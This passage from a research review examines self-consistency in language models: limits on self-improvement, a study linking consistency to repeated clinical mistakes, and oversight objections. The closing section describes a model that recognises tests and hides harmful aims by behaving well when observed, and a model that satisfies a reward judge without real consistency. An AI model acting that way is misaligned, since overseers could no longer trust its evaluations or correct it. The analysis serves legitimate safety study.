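Suppose α is twice β and b is zero. If a solver starts with an uncertainty of 1.0 and a gap of 0.4, its uncertainty will fall by 0.8, to 0.2. If the starting gap is 0.2, its uncertainty will fall by only 0.4. So a model whose checks add little to its answers can improve only a little, however long it trains.

Sun and colleagues borrowed the form of these equations from physics, rather than deriving it from how neural networks learn, and then checked whether it fitted. Over ten passes of training, exponential curves closely fitted the uncertainties of one small model, Phi-4-mini, with R² above 0.9. The model's accuracy, measured on the training problems, rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

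The theory may also explain why newer models might gain less. In a comparison of three versions of a one-billion-parameter model, the version already trained with reinforcement learning (estimated α of 16) improved much more slowly than the version that had only basic training (estimated α of 146).

Replacing some of the kept answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised the limit on the benchmark where DeepSeek-V3 was much better. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH rose from 49.2% to 52.5%, averaged over three schedules. On GSM8K, the small model had already reached 88.7% through its own training, compared with 91.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and its accuracy fell slightly, to 87.9%. Adding the outside answers early, late or throughout changed accuracy by at most about two points.

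The theory is weak as an account of truth because it defines capability as low uncertainty. By this definition, a model that answers 0 to every question with complete confidence would be highly capable. The equations describe when a model stops becoming more certain, and certainty and accuracy happened to rise together in these experiments. The equations cannot produce the peak and collapse on DAPO.

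### Consistency and clinical mistakes

The studies discussed so far trained models or probes. Mancoridis and Hitzig instead compared existing models to see whether the more consistent ones are safer to use. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attack.

For each benchmark question, the model named a concept that the question relied on. It then wrote something with a specified property and, in a second prompt, judged whether its text had that property or solved the question it had written. There were 12 such tests. Because chance agreement differs between them, the researchers rescaled each score:

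(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement. These are four of the tests, averaged over all ten models:

| The model writes | The consistent reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An example with at least one false attribute | Not all the attributes hold | 0.91 |
| A valid example of a concept | The example is valid | 0.89 |
| A question to which no original option is right | "None of the above" | 0.40 |
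| A right answer with an incomplete explanation | The explanation is incomplete | −0.08 |

The results were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of a test's runs gave that test's most common outcome.

The researchers then used a dataset of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was really anxiety. The model said the symptoms fitted anxiety and advised emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared, when it should have given urgent safety instructions first. For each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of these mistakes that each model repeated. A mistake that involved three concepts counted as a third of a mistake for each.

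To separate consistency from medical knowledge, they also measured each model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for each concept. They fitted

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × (exam accuracy) + β₂ × (consistency).

The estimate of β₂ was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. An increase in consistency of one standard deviation (0.21 across model-concept pairs) multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the *consistency dilemma*, because consistency makes a model easier to use in automated systems but was also associated with more of these mistakes.

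The analysis has 440 pairs of model and concept, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The pairs probably come from only nine models, since the appendix reports that the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the medical part, and 440 is one short of nine models times 49 concepts. Pairs from the same model are not independent, because whatever makes a model do poorly on chest pain may also make it do poorly on seizures. The p-value was below one in a million when the standard errors allowed only for similarities within a concept, but it rose to 0.036 when they also allowed for similarities within a model. Even that may be too low, since this correction is unreliable with so few models.

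The association was also almost entirely between models. Across concepts within the same model, β₂ fell to 0.147 and was not significant (p = 0.66). If models repeated mistakes because they confirmed their own errors, we would expect a model to repeat more of them on the concepts where it was most consistent. The estimate doesn't support this, but its 95% range, roughly −0.5 to 0.8, is too wide to rule it out.

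With so few models, almost any trait that differs between them could produce the association. Exam accuracy is a weak control for such traits. It averaged 90%, which leaves little room to separate good models from very good ones. It also measures knowledge, whereas many of the clinical mistakes were failures to mention something urgent. A model can correctly identify chest tightness as a possible heart problem on an exam and still put the warning too late in its reply.

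One possible explanation for the result is a habit of saying yes. In 10 of the 12 tests, the prompts are worded so that "yes" is always the consistent reply, even when the model has to recognise a flaw. A model that answered yes to everything would get a perfect score on all 10, and subtracting chance agreement doesn't correct for this. A model that readily agrees might also accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this habit from consistency.

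The test on incomplete explanations makes the result even harder to interpret. Without this test, β₂ falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.236). A model scores high on the test when it identifies what its own explanation left out, so high scores should go with fewer omissions in medical advice. Yet including the test strengthens the link between consistency and mistakes. Perhaps models that usually explain things thoroughly sometimes fail to write an incomplete explanation when asked. If they then correctly answer that nothing is missing, the test counts them as inconsistent.

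The study is a good reason not to treat a high consistency score as a sign that a model is safe. It is not evidence that making a model more consistent causes mistakes, because the researchers trained no models and describe their analysis as observational. A direct test would train copies of one model to different levels of consistency and count how many of the 215 mistakes each copy repeats.

### Whether consistent models are easier to oversee

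Pres and colleagues also discuss objections that have less to do with accuracy. A model under strong pressure to be consistent may become rigid and do worse on tasks where the right response depends on context. They regard this as an open question. If a reward model trained on human feedback judges consistency, the model being trained can also learn to satisfy that judge without becoming consistent, and people are especially easy to persuade with plausible explanations.

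A more speculative objection is that consistency across many situations may lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, because one representation is more compact than thousands of separate habits. This could help the model recognise when developers are testing it. If its aims were harmful, it could then consistently hide them by behaving well when observed.

Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour faithfully should be easier to oversee, because it might report a deceptive intention. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain with more consistency checks. They still recommend separate tests for deception and for awareness of being tested.

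This reply is strongest when the training compares a model's descriptions of its behaviour with behaviour that others can observe. For example, a developer can test a model's statement that it would refuse a request by making the request. Agreement between a generator and a validator doesn't provide such a test, because the model produces both the answer and the verdict. An overseer still has to compare the answer with something else to find out whether it is true.
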